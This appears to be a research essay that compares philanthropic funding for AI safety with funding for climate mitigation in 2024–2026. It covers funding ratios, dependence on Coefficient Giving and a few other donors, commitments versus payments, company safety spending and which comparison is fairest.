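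AI philanthropy also funds work other than safety. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025. According to *Top 20 foundations funding AI research*, by the grant-search company Granted, it also awarded $18 million to fellows in its AI2050 programme and $11 million to teams that use AI to study archaeology, history and literature. Granted's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) puts foundation money for AI of every kind at about half a billion dollars. That looks too low for a yearly total, because the safety funders in Manifund's table alone gave more in 2025.

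Climate foundations sometimes fund AI safety too. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, for meetings at which leading scientists from different countries discuss the risks of AI. Manifund's table does not list Packard. Grants like these are easy to miss, but they would not change the total much unless there were hundreds of them.

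Coefficient has also started to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. To keep its policy funding free of any financial interest, it gives the shares to a charity that buys mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). According to Manifund, Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A dollar invested this way might support AI safety when the company spends it and malaria prevention when the charity sells the shares, so both causes could claim it. The ratio compares gifts, so it should leave out money that buys shares. It isn't clear whether Coefficient's billion for 2026 includes any of this money.

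Venture capital and government money pay for similar work but don't belong in a count of giving. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268 million of venture equity in safety start-ups and finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The chip company NVIDIA has promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Manifund leaves this out of its table, where it would add $50 million a year at NVIDIA's valuation.

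The 2026 total therefore ranges from about $1.67 billion to about $2.1 billion, depending on what counts as AI safety. The lower figure includes only a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's money, and the higher one includes Coefficient's biosecurity programme and Humanity AI. This range is smaller than the difference between Manifund's total and the cautious total.

### The ratio in 2024, 2025 and 2026

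The bulletin has no column for 2024, but adding up figures for individual funders gives a total of about $260 million. Coefficient committed $168 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million. Longview gave at most about $30 million, since a member of its staff described 2025's $60 million as more than double the year before. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million. Trace's estimates imply that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $7 million over its first two calendar years. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, lists about $5 million from the Future of Life Institute, $3 million from an AI industry fund and $1.5 million from Manifund. The total excludes Macroscopic, and would be about $290 million if Macroscopic gave as much in 2024 as in 2025.

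ClimateWorks has no totals yet for 2025 or 2026, so the table below uses the 2024 climate figures for both years. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Climate, foundations and individuals | Climate, foundations only | AI safety | Ratio, all climate giving | Ratio, foundations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.7–18.4 | 6 | 0.26 | 45–71 | 23 |
| 2025 | 11.7–18.4 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 0.57 | 21–32 | 11 |
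| 2026 | 11.7–18.4 (assumed) | 6 (assumed) | 1.85 | 6–10 | 3 |

Neither ratio compares quite the same things on both sides. The ratio that uses all climate giving is somewhat too high, because the climate total includes an estimate of all gifts from individuals, large and small. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI safety, so the AI safety total misses most small direct donations to research groups. The foundation-only ratio is too low, because it leaves out individuals on the climate side, while much of the AI safety money comes from rich individuals who give through Longview, Astralis or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A matched ratio would probably lie between the two. The foundation-only ratio is based on more reliable numbers.

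There are early signs that climate funding held level or rose in 2025, so assuming it stayed flat probably underestimates climate giving slightly. If foundations had kept increasing their climate giving by 25% a year, they would give about $9.4 billion in 2026, and the foundations-only ratio would be 5 instead of 3. If their giving had fallen by a fifth, the ratio would be 2.6.

Using the cautious AI total of $1.34 billion, climate giving is 9 to 14 times as large as AI safety giving, or 4.5 times if only foundations' climate giving is counted. Changing which grants count has a smaller effect. For 2026, the foundations-only ratio ranges from 2.9 with the broad AI total to 3.6 with the narrow one. For 2025, it ranges from 9 if the AI total includes Coefficient's biosecurity grants and Schmidt's other AI programmes to 12 if it excludes Coefficient's second fund. Counting adaptation as climate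 giving would raise the 2026 ratio to about 3.7.

The ratio of climate giving to AI safety giving has fallen about sevenfold in two years, but the gap in dollars has barely changed. At the midpoint of ClimateWorks' range, climate received about $14.8 billion more than AI safety in 2024 and will receive about $13.2 billion more in 2026. The change is huge for a donor who thinks each doubling of a small field adds a lot, but modest for one who cares about how much work each field can pay for. Another large shift could follow soon. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

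### Promises on one side, payments on the other

The AI figures are mostly commitments, meaning the full sum that a funder promises when it makes a grant, while the climate figures are mostly payments. The two are equal when annual giving is constant, but commitments are much larger than payments when giving is growing fast.

In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the progress of AI. Counted as a commitment, the grant adds the full amount to AI safety giving in 2026 and nothing in 2027 or 2028. ClimateWorks would count about $23 million in each year if it knew the grant's dates. Counting commitments therefore makes the ratio of climate giving to AI safety giving look too low in 2026 and too high in the next two years, even though Epoch's income hardly changes.

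The same thing happens across the whole field. Suppose every AI safety grant lasted three years and funders paid each in equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the award. Payments in 2026 would then be a third of the total committed in 2024, 2025 and 2026, or about $890 million. All climate giving would be 13 to 21 times that amount, instead of 6 to 10 times AI safety giving, and climate giving by foundations alone would be nearly 7 times, instead of 3. If every grant lasted two years, payments would be about $1.2 billion and climate giving by foundations would be 5 times as large.

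Most AI safety grants probably last less than three years. BlueDot's rapid grants go to small projects that may take weeks, and Redwood's $70 million covers two years. But the largest grants affect the total most, and Coefficient says it has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. A reasonable guess for the 2026 ratio of climate to AI safety giving, measured by payments, seems to be around 4 or 5 counting only foundations, or roughly 8 to 15 counting all climate giving. This guess depends on an assumption about grant length that nobody has checked.

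Climate funders also make large multi-year commitments. At the UN climate conference in late 2023, a group of philanthropies committed $450 million over three years to cutting methane and other short-lived pollutants, according to Esmaeili and colleagues. If ClimateWorks had counted this the way AI safety funders count their grants, the 2023 foundation total would have included the whole sum and been up to 9% higher. The difference in counting methods is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the climate total also includes some commitments, for grants whose length ClimateWorks doesn't know.

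### Where the hundredfold gap came from

The claim that climate gets a hundred times as much philanthropic money as AI safety was once about right. 80,000 Hours estimates that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020. Donors gave $6 billion to $10 billion to climate mitigation that year, which is 120 to 200 times as much, though the $50 million may have included some money that wasn't philanthropic.

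For 2024 the claim depended on an undercount. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a total of $111 million for that year, including $10 million from a US government research programme. ClimateWorks' 2024 range is 105 to 165 times that total. But the post includes only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, which now says it committed $168 million. The post counts research on risks from advanced AI but leaves out much of the other work, and it used the public grants database from January 2025, before late entries could appear. Replacing that one number nearly doubles the total, and the fuller count of $260 million lowers the ratio to between 45 and 71.

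Todd's chart also shows a hundredfold gap, but it includes government money, so it can't support a claim about philanthropy.

Total climate giving would be 100 times AI safety giving in 2026 only if donors gave between $117 million and $184 million to AI safety that year. Coefficient committed about twice the upper figure in August.

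## How much does each field depend on a few donors?

AI safety depends heavily on one funder, unlike climate. Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away Good Ventures' money, supplied about 70% of AI safety giving in 2025. The Bezos Earth Fund, the largest American environmental funder in 2021, supplied about 15% of what foundations gave to climate mitigation that year, and 4% to 7% of the total when gifts from individuals are included. An organisation in either field can still rely on one or two donors for most of its budget.

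### How large are the largest shares?

Based on the rows in Manifund's bulletin, Coefficient's share of AI safety giving was 72% in 2025 and would be 54% in 2026. Coefficient's own lower figure for 2025 gives 69%. The fall in 2026 depends on other funders carrying out their plans, and Coefficient's share would be 75% under the more cautious total for the year. It's too early to say that AI safety has become less dependent on Coefficient.

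Good Ventures' share is somewhat lower than Coefficient's, because Coefficient also directs other donors' money. But Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gives to AI safety in other ways. He provided nearly half of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest.

Benjamin Todd reached a similar result in late 2024, estimating in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, and that organisations it supported often got about 80% of their money from it. Todd had just helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and so knew the field's finances, but the post includes no calculation. Adding up the 2024 grants by funder puts Coefficient's share at about 65%.

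One estimate implies that AI safety depends less on Coefficient Giving than the funder-by-funder total suggests. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate mitigation received about 20 times as much as AI safety, based on $9 billion to $15 billion for climate. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The article doesn't list what it counted, so the funder-by-funder total is easier to trust.

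For climate, Fortune reported that the Bezos Earth Fund gave $519 million in 2021. Figures for other large givers come from Inside Philanthropy's *Green Heavyweights* (2022), a ranking of American funders. The ranking counts all environmental grants, including Packard's support for an aquarium, so the shares below are probably upper limits for every funder except Bezos.

| Funder | Grants in 2021, $ million | Share of foundation climate giving | Share including individuals |
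|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos Earth Fund | 519 | 15% | 4–7% |
| Hewlett Foundation | 293 | 9% | 2–4% |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | 275 | 8% | 2–4% |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 196 | 6% | 2–3% |
| Packard Foundation | 177 | 5% | 1–2% |
| Sequoia Climate Foundation | 126 | 4% | 1–2% |

The table leaves out the Gates Foundation, whose $398 million went to farm development, and MacKenzie Scott, whose $384 million is a rough estimate that includes general gifts to groups with several aims. The ranking itself leaves out funders based abroad, such as the Children's Investment Fund Foundation in London, the Oak Foundation in Geneva, the IKEA Foundation and Quadrature Climate Foundation.

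*Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy* (Kavate and Harris, 2021) reports that the ten largest foundations provided half of American climate funding in the years before it was published, and the top five about 35%. The five largest funders in the table gave at most about 43% of climate funding worldwide, but because this is an upper bound and has a different geographic scope, comparing it with the 35% doesn't show whether concentration has risen or fallen.

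Bezos's share has probably fallen since 2021. Lake (2026), in *Jeff Bezos is giving $25 million to protect the Pacific*, puts the fund's grants at about $2.4 billion since 2020, or roughly $360 million a year. That is 6% of what foundations gave to climate mitigation in 2024, and some of it went to purposes other than mitigation. But Bezos promised $10 billion by 2030, which would require the fund to give about $1.8 billion a year from now on. If all of that went to mitigation, Bezos would supply around a quarter of foundation giving to mitigation.

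### One number for concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The result, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, works for donors too. It equals 1 if a single donor gives everything and 0.1 if ten donors give equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration.

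In AI safety in 2025, the squares of the donors' shares of giving add up to 0.54. Coefficient's 72% share contributes 0.52, Longview's 11% contributes 0.01, and all the others together contribute less than Longview.

| Field and year | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2025 | 72% | 0.54 | 2 |
| AI safety, 2026, as planned | 54% | 0.33 | 3 |
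| AI safety, 2026, cautious total | 75% | 0.57 | 2 |
| Climate, foundations, 2021 | 15% | 0.08 | 12 |
| Climate, foundations and individuals, 2021 | 4–7% | 0.01–0.02 | 60 or more |

The climate rows use the Inside Philanthropy ranking, but leave out ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation, which mostly pass on other funders' money, and use only the climate figure for Bezos. Counting all other environmental giving as climate money raises the index, and leaving out foreign foundations lowers it. Adding four foreign foundations as large as Hewlett would raise the index only from 0.08 to 0.11. The last row also assumes that no individual gave on the scale of the biggest foundations.

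The index slightly overstates concentration in AI safety because it counts each adviser or pooled fund as one donor. Astralis, for instance, says no single donor dominates its fund. But splitting Longview and Astralis into their individual donors would barely change the index, because Coefficient accounts for almost all of its value.

The index probably makes the climate field look safer than it is. It treats donors' decisions as independent, but billionaires funded roughly two thirds of the 25 grantmakers in the ranking, and many of them face the same political pressure. Their money also tends to go to the same recipients. *Climate Funding Surged Last Year Thanks to Pledges from Billionaires* includes ClimateWorks' finding that a very small group of recipients got more than half of the mitigation money for Africa, Brazil, China and Europe.

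### When the main funder says no

In a field with one dominant funder, work that the funder won't support can lack money however good it is. By late 2024, according to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds can feel, outreach to high school students, and the "rationality community", a loose network of people interested in clear reasoning who were among the first to worry about AI. It also gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the United States, which didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. As a foundation, it couldn't fund political campaigns.

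Todd guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. They therefore had to meet a higher standard in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, 1.5 to 3 times as high by Todd's estimate. The fund gave out more than $19 million, exceeding its initial target of $5 million to $15 million, but still left funding gaps.

Good Ventures may have been right about each category, but an outsider can't easily tell, because a group that closes for lack of money can't show what it would have achieved. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand grants for technical safety research, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants there in the meantime.

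Some of these gaps have since narrowed, partly with Moskovitz's own money. He is helping to fund Lightcone Commons, which is run by people from Lightcone, one of the rationality groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Several of the Commons' evaluators also come from the rationality community. The same fortune can therefore fund quite different judgements, which the index misses because it tracks where the money comes from.

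A smaller funder's decision can matter just as much to a single grantee. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher, three days after announcing it, because of the researcher's public statements.

### When a large donor leaves

AI safety lost a major donor in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened that February and had committed about $160 million by September. AI safety was one of several causes it supported. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, a day after the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, and some that had been paid faced claims from the bankruptcy estate. The charity group Effective Ventures later agreed to return about $27 million.

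Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from groups that had lost their grants. It also paused most of its new grants on long-term risks while it decided how much to raise its standards, since more people now wanted the remaining money. Having a second large funder helped, but it couldn't replace all the lost funding.

Losing Coefficient would be far worse for AI safety than losing the Bezos Earth Fund would be for climate. If Coefficient had given nothing in 2025, the other AI safety funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much to keep the total unchanged. If the Bezos Earth Fund had stopped giving in 2021, the other foundations would have had to give 18% more to climate. If a group lost a funder that provided 80% of its budget, its remaining donors would have to give five times as much to make up the difference.

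There is no sign that Coefficient plans to leave, but some groups are trying to protect themselves. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five funders behind the research group's 2025 commitments and argues that having a variety of funders will help it through changes in funding. The five are less varied than they look, because Coefficient is one of them and has also funded another, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A third, the AI Safety Fund, appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

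The clearest recent case of a donor pulling back from climate is Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy, which in March 2025 cut its European unit, its American policy team and most of the staff who worked with other climate organisations (Gelles, 2025, New York Times). People familiar with Gates's thinking told Gelles that Gates saw little chance of influencing Washington while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. Breakthrough kept investing in clean-energy companies, but ClimateWorks doesn't count investments as giving, so a move from grants to investments lowers its climate total even if Gates spends as much as before.

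The Bezos Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation supplied 61% of the money for the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' plans to cut emissions, in the year before the Earth Fund's support ended. ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative* describes an $18 million, three-year grant that ended on schedule. The last payment came in November 2023, a year before President Trump's re-election, and the group hadn't asked for more. Weston's *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group* reported fears that Bezos was bowing to Trump. Politics may have affected the chance of a renewal, but the dates don't support the idea that Bezos cut the grant short.

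The Bezos Earth Fund's recent announcements include $100 million for green spaces in eight American cities, $34 million for new clothing materials and a project to save 100 threatened species. Most of these grants will do little to cut emissions, though they may be worthwhile for other reasons. Mitigation groups could therefore receive little of the remaining $7 billion, even if Bezos pays out all of it.

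### Are outside gifts worth 2 to 5 times as much?

Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least cost-effective AI safety grants Good Ventures thinks worth making. It made the claim in an October 2025 article asking people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. The article gives reasons but no calculation.

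There are good reasons for other donors to fund AI safety. Good Ventures turns down some groups that Coefficient thinks are excellent. Policy groups gain credibility from funders who share their politics or come from their country. New donors may spot things Coefficient has missed, and Coefficient thinks the whole field is still short of money. Many grantees also want less than half of their funding to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let Good Ventures give another.

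The value of a match from Good Ventures is easy to overrate, because Good Ventures could have given the money elsewhere. Suppose $1 of its marginal grant does 1 unit of good, and $1 to another group does 1.5 units. If an outside donor gives that group $1 and Good Ventures adds $1, the group does 3 units of good. Good Ventures' dollar could have done 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside gift added 2. If the group does 3 units of good per dollar, the gift adds 5. If it does only 1, the gift adds 1, the same as without the match.

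Todd's estimate of the higher bar was also 1.5 to 3, which would produce exactly Coefficient's range. This is probably a coincidence. The two effects shouldn't be combined, because Todd's higher bar applied to groups that Good Ventures mostly didn't fund, and they can't attract a match from it. For those groups, 1.5 to 3 seems a better guess than 2 to 5. For groups that Good Ventures does fund, Todd thought that a donor who widened the funding base could do only "somewhat" better than Good Ventures.

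Coefficient wants more donors, which is a reason for caution about its claim. But it is admitting that its main client's last dollars do much less good than another donor's could, and a fundraiser has little reason to invent that. The claim covers only grants picked by Coefficient's staff, so it doesn't show how much good donors would do by choosing grants themselves.

It may also be out of date. Funders other than Coefficient gave about $157 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned about $850 million for 2026. If much of the new money went into the same gaps, the advantage has shrunk.

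### What a large funder does well

Finding good grants takes staff time, which a large funder can spread over hundreds of grants. Manifund estimates that about 75 of Coefficient's 217 staff effectively work on AI safety. Someone giving $500,000 a year can't hire one good specialist without spending a large part of that money. Applicants also save time if one proposal can cover most of their budget, and a central funder can see when two groups are about to do the same work.

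Adding funders can cause problems. The main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund was its first with two funders instead of one. The head of the company that runs it said the process "created confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions and left some applications unfunded even though evaluators had recommended them. One bad round doesn't show that shared funding can't work.

The organization that finds recipients doesn't have to be the one that funds them, however. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors to AI safety, and each of them makes the final decision. ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation do something similar for climate when they find recipients for many funders at once. Coefficient's advice reduces the risk from one funder leaving, but it does less to prevent everyone from making the same mistake, because the donors still rely on its view of what matters.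 Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund offer a more independent opinion.

### Donors who give to both

A few donors support both fields, but they usually give far more to one. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's organisations gave $154 million to environmental work in 2021, and Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025. Packard gives far more to the environment than the few hundred thousand dollars it has spent on AI safety meetings. Open Philanthropy was also on the 2021 environmental list, with $54 million, but mainly because of its farm animal welfare grants. The Bezos Earth Fund's $30 million AI Grand Challenge pays for using AI on problems such as identifying plant species, so it doesn't count as AI safety giving.

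The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, favours AI safety over climate. In 2026 it added a climate round of $2 million to $4 million, but its main round, most of which goes to AI safety, was worth 16 to 32 times as much. The climate round closed to applications in June, and by 1 November the fund hadn't published any recommendations from it.

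## What does philanthropy pay for in each field, and is giving-to-giving the fair comparison?

Gifts make up less than 1% of the money that goes into cutting emissions, and probably between a third and a half of the money that goes into AI safety. Climate donors mostly pay for campaigns, policy design, lawsuits and early ideas. AI safety donors have paid for much of the independent field, including its research groups and staff training. Comparing total giving is a sensible start for someone choosing between charities, but it doesn't show how much of each field's work depends on gifts.

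### What climate donors buy

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025* (2025) forecast that the world would invest $2.2 trillion in clean energy that year. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for 2026, after growth of 4% to 7%, which puts 2025 closer to $2.1 trillion. Climate mitigation giving of about $15 billion, the middle of ClimateWorks' range for 2024, is about 0.7% of that investment. Foundations' $6 billion is 0.3%.

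The IEA's total covers renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emissions fuels, efficiency and electrification. It is only a rough measure of climate spending. Grids account for about $550 billion of the 2026 figure, and they also carry power from coal plants. The total also leaves out forests and farming, which climate donors fund heavily.

Donors can't add much hardware to a market where, by the IEA's estimate, the world spends around $665 billion a year on renewable power projects. If foundations had spent on them all of the $840 million that Menon and Dooley report for clean electricity, they would have covered less than half a day of that spending.

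Much climate funding goes to changing what governments, companies and voters do. Between 2019 and 2023, the regional figures in Esmaeili and colleagues add up to about $380 million a year from foundations for public engagement, which covers communications, grassroots organising and work with businesses. Another $295 million a year went to governance, diplomacy and legal work. Together these make up about a fifth of foundation giving for mitigation. The full share for advocacy and policy is higher, because ClimateWorks files a campaign against coal power under fossil fuels and an effort to reform electricity utilities under clean electricity.

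Climate philanthropy pays for some work that a solar developer has little reason to fund because it can't sell the results. The Clean Air Task Force, for instance, helps up to 20 developing-country governments regulate fossil fuels, according to Charity Navigator's *Climate Change Fund* (2026). Our Children's Trust, a nonprofit law firm, has won climate rulings for young people in Montana and Hawaii, according to the Johnson Center, a philanthropy research institute. More than 20 philanthropies set up the Global Methane Hub in 2021 with $223 million. It has helped develop tools for enforcing methane rules, including satellites that find leaks.

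### What AI safety donors buy

AI safety donors also fund policy work and campaigns. Manifund lists liability laws, data-centre certification and off-switches for AI systems among Jaan Tallinn's priorities. But donors also pay for basic parts of the field that universities, public agencies and industry provide for climate. Coefficient Giving's largest grants of 2026 support whole research organisations, and BlueDot has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, many of them to people starting out in the field.

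Some donors have tried to pay for inspections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between rival AI labs. The inspectors would look for security risks before a model's release, such as a lab leak. Public inspectors do comparable work at nuclear power plants.

Governments pay for some AI safety work. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, budgeted £66 million (about $88 million) for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and plans £60 million a year after that through 2029–30. Even a little inflation would reduce what that flat budget buys each year. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, reports a budget of $11 million and requests $28 million for fiscal 2027. The stated purpose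 of the request is to speed up AI innovation and the spread of American AI, so some of the money may do little for safety.

The two institutes together spend about $100 million a year. This figure excludes other countries' institutes and public research grants, so it is a minimum and may be well below total public spending. *A genealogy of AI safety* must have counted public money much more broadly to rank government funding above philanthropy.

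### A rough estimate for the companies

The leading AI companies don't seem to publish their safety budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them from staff or computing power, and both methods are crude.

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests around 300 people. At $1 million each for pay and overheads, they would cost $300 million a year. Computing power is the other large cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each spent that much and used 1% to 5% of it for safety, together they would add $150 million to $750 million a year.

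The total comes to between $450 million and $1.05 billion, with a midpoint of $750 million. Only the planeload of people and the $5 billion have a source. The cost per person, the share of computing power and the assumption that the three companies are alike are guesses. The real figure for 2025 could easily be higher, because AI companies have grown fast since 2024. It also depends on what counts as safety spending, since training a chatbot to refuse help with a weapon makes it both safer and easier to sell.

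By these numbers, donors supplied about 40% of the roughly $1.4 billion that went to AI safety in 2025, and about 85% of the money that didn't come from companies. The 40% share rises to 51% with the low estimate of company spending and falls to 33% with the high one. A fuller count of government money would lower all of these shares, but the uncounted money would have to be enormous to bring them near climate's 0.7%.

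### The case for comparing giving with giving

A donor with $10,000 can give it to a climate charity or an AI safety charity, but cannot move a pension fund's billions out of wind farms. For the donor's decision, the charities' income matters more than the size of the electricity industry.

Investors also want a profit. The IEA's *The financial choices shaping our energy futures* (2026) reports that commercial sources financed 85% of energy projects in advanced economies in 2025, and 67% in emerging and developing ones. An investor will build a solar farm if it looks profitable, but won't pay for a study of how to redesign electricity prices if every competitor would benefit too. A field can therefore have trillions of dollars of investment and still be short of policy researchers.

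Many investors would have bought clean energy even if they didn't care about the climate. In the first quarter of 2026, after war in the Middle East disrupted fuel supplies, shipments of Chinese solar panels to the Philippines were three times the 2025 level, according to the IEA. The buyers needed electricity, and their panels also cut emissions. But a donor can learn almost nothing from these purchases about whether a campaign group in Manila has enough staff.

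Falling prices can also make climate look more neglected to a donor who measures neglect by total spending. The IEA finds that annual spending on renewable power has fallen since 2024, partly because solar panels became cheaper. If a country builds the same solar farms for less money, total spending falls.

But charitable money pays for similar things in the two fields. A $1 million grant in either one buys a few years' work from a small team of lawyers, researchers or campaigners, who might change a law that affects the whole economy. This is probably the best reason to compare giving with giving.

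### The case against

Climate charities benefit from work that other people pay for. A group arguing for faster wind permits can use public energy statistics and university research, and wind developers, who would profit from the change, may lobby for it with their own money. AI safety groups have fewer rich allies, since the richest AI companies make money from the technology that creates the risk. Donors to AI safety therefore have to fund more of the work themselves, so the giving-to-giving ratio understates how much better resourced climate work is.

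That argument can go too far, because climate charities also have rich opponents. Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fossil fuel companies are much better funded, even when it comes to public money. The IEA expects around $1.2 trillion to go into oil, gas and coal in 2026. The usual ratios don't subtract opponents' spending in either field.

AI companies' own safety teams also complicate the comparison, because they may do some of the research that charities fund. If a company would have run the same experiment within a year, a charity that pays for it gets the result up to a year sooner, and the company doesn't control that result. That can still be valuable, but it's worth less than the discovery itself. This affects technical safety grants more than policy grants, since companies are unlikely to pay for campaigns to restrict their own products.

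How much donors should rely on companies' safety work depends on whether it will last. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had revised its safety policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model merely because it didn't yet know how to make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Its seven outside reviewers gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but the change in the written policies is easy to check. A company could weaken its promises while raising its safety budget, but a donor who leaves a type of research to the companies is betting that competition won't lead them to cut it.

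Company money can also distort the charitable work it supports. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropic partners, including the Packard Foundation and Tallinn. One of its purposes is to support independent tests of the most advanced AI systems, which these companies make. There is no sign that the companies interfered, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant might hesitate to criticise them. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

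OpenAI further blurs the line between company and charity. When the Future of Life Institute asked whether the company had a plan to keep highly capable AI under control, OpenAI's answer included the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience. The same grants could then count both as philanthropy and as evidence of the company's own responsibility.

### Three other ways to count

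Donors who reject the giving-to-giving ratio could instead compare all spending, all spending not made for profit, or only spending on advocacy and policy. The table shows each measure for AI safety in 2025 and for climate in the nearest available year.

| What counts | Climate | AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, from foundations and individuals | $15 billion | $570 million | 26 |
| All spending | $2.1 trillion | $1.4 billion | 1,500 |
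| All spending not made for profit | $300–700 billion | $670 million | 450–1,050 |
| Foundation giving for advocacy and policy | $1.2 billion | $100–200 million | 6–12 |

Counting all spending raises the ratio almost sixtyfold. Even if companies spent ten times as much on safety as guessed, the ratio would still be over 250. But this measure counts ordinary purchases and investments as if they were grants.

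Counting only spending not made for profit removes most of that problem. The climate figure adds philanthropy to an estimate based on IEA figures, in which 15% to 33% of energy projects relied on non-commercial money. It is probably too high, because a public bank that lends to a wind farm usually expects the loan back. Todd's chart puts government and grant money for climate at $100 billion, which would lower the ratio to about 150. The AI figure adds the $100 million for the two government institutes to philanthropy and leaves out company spending. Some company safety work earns nothing and could arguably be included, which would halve the ratio.

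Counting only advocacy and policy changes the ratio much less. A fifth of climate foundation money went to public engagement, governance, diplomacy and legal work, which would be about $1.2 billion of the 2024 total. Subtracting Coefficient's $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding from AI safety giving leaves a little over $200 million. Some of that also paid for technical research, so the table assumes that between half and nearly all of it went to policy and advocacy.

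The result is a ratio of 6 to 12. The comparable foundations-only ratio for 2025 is 11, so this measure lowers the ratio or leaves it about the same. But if half of all climate foundation money supports policy work in practice, including grants not labeled as policy, the ratio rises to 15 to 30. AI grants have a similar labeling problem, because some of the people trained through fieldbuilding go into policy. This would be the best measure for a donor who mainly wants to change laws, but no one has good data for it.

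The giving-to-giving ratio is still the most useful single number for choosing between charities, because both sides are money that donors gave away and could have given elsewhere. A donor then has to ask who else would pay for a particular piece of work. A ratio of 26 or 1,500 doesn't show that AI companies already employ interpretability researchers, or that few investors will pay for a climate lawsuit.

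### Small grants and large budgets

Donors can also use a relatively small grant to mobilise additional public or private funding. Evard (2025) calls this leverage in *Climate Philanthropy Under Pressure*, a master's thesis on American foundations.

The value of such a grant depends on how much it raises the chance of a change, how much money the change would move, and how much more good that money does in its new use. Suppose a $1 million grant raises by one percentage point the chance that a government moves $1 billion into clean energy research. On average, the grant moves $10 million. If each of those dollars does a fifth as much extra good as a dollar given straight to a charity, the grant achieves as much as $2 million of ordinary giving. A field with large public budgets could therefore be a better place for the next gift than a field with none.

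AI safety has little public money for philanthropy to steer. To raise the UK AI Security Institute's budget by $10 million on average, a grant would need a one-in-eight chance of doubling it. A $1 million grant might have that chance in a good year, since a small, new budget may be easier to double than a large, old one. But AI policy can also affect how companies spend their money. If a law led OpenAI to use another 1% of its 2024 research computing for safety, that would be worth $50 million a year, over half the institute's budget.

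It is hard to estimate how much a grant raises the chance of success, and in a crowded field the increase can be tiny. If dozens of groups are already lobbying over the same $1 billion, another $1 million might raise the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, which would move only $100,000 on average.

Charities also have an incentive to overstate their leverage. In a Charity Navigator summary, the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, says governments have invested over $2 billion in the field, "catalyzed in part by its work". The institute moved about $200 million if it deserves credit for 10% of that, but only about $20 million if it deserves credit for 1%. Other groups may also be claiming some of the same dollars.

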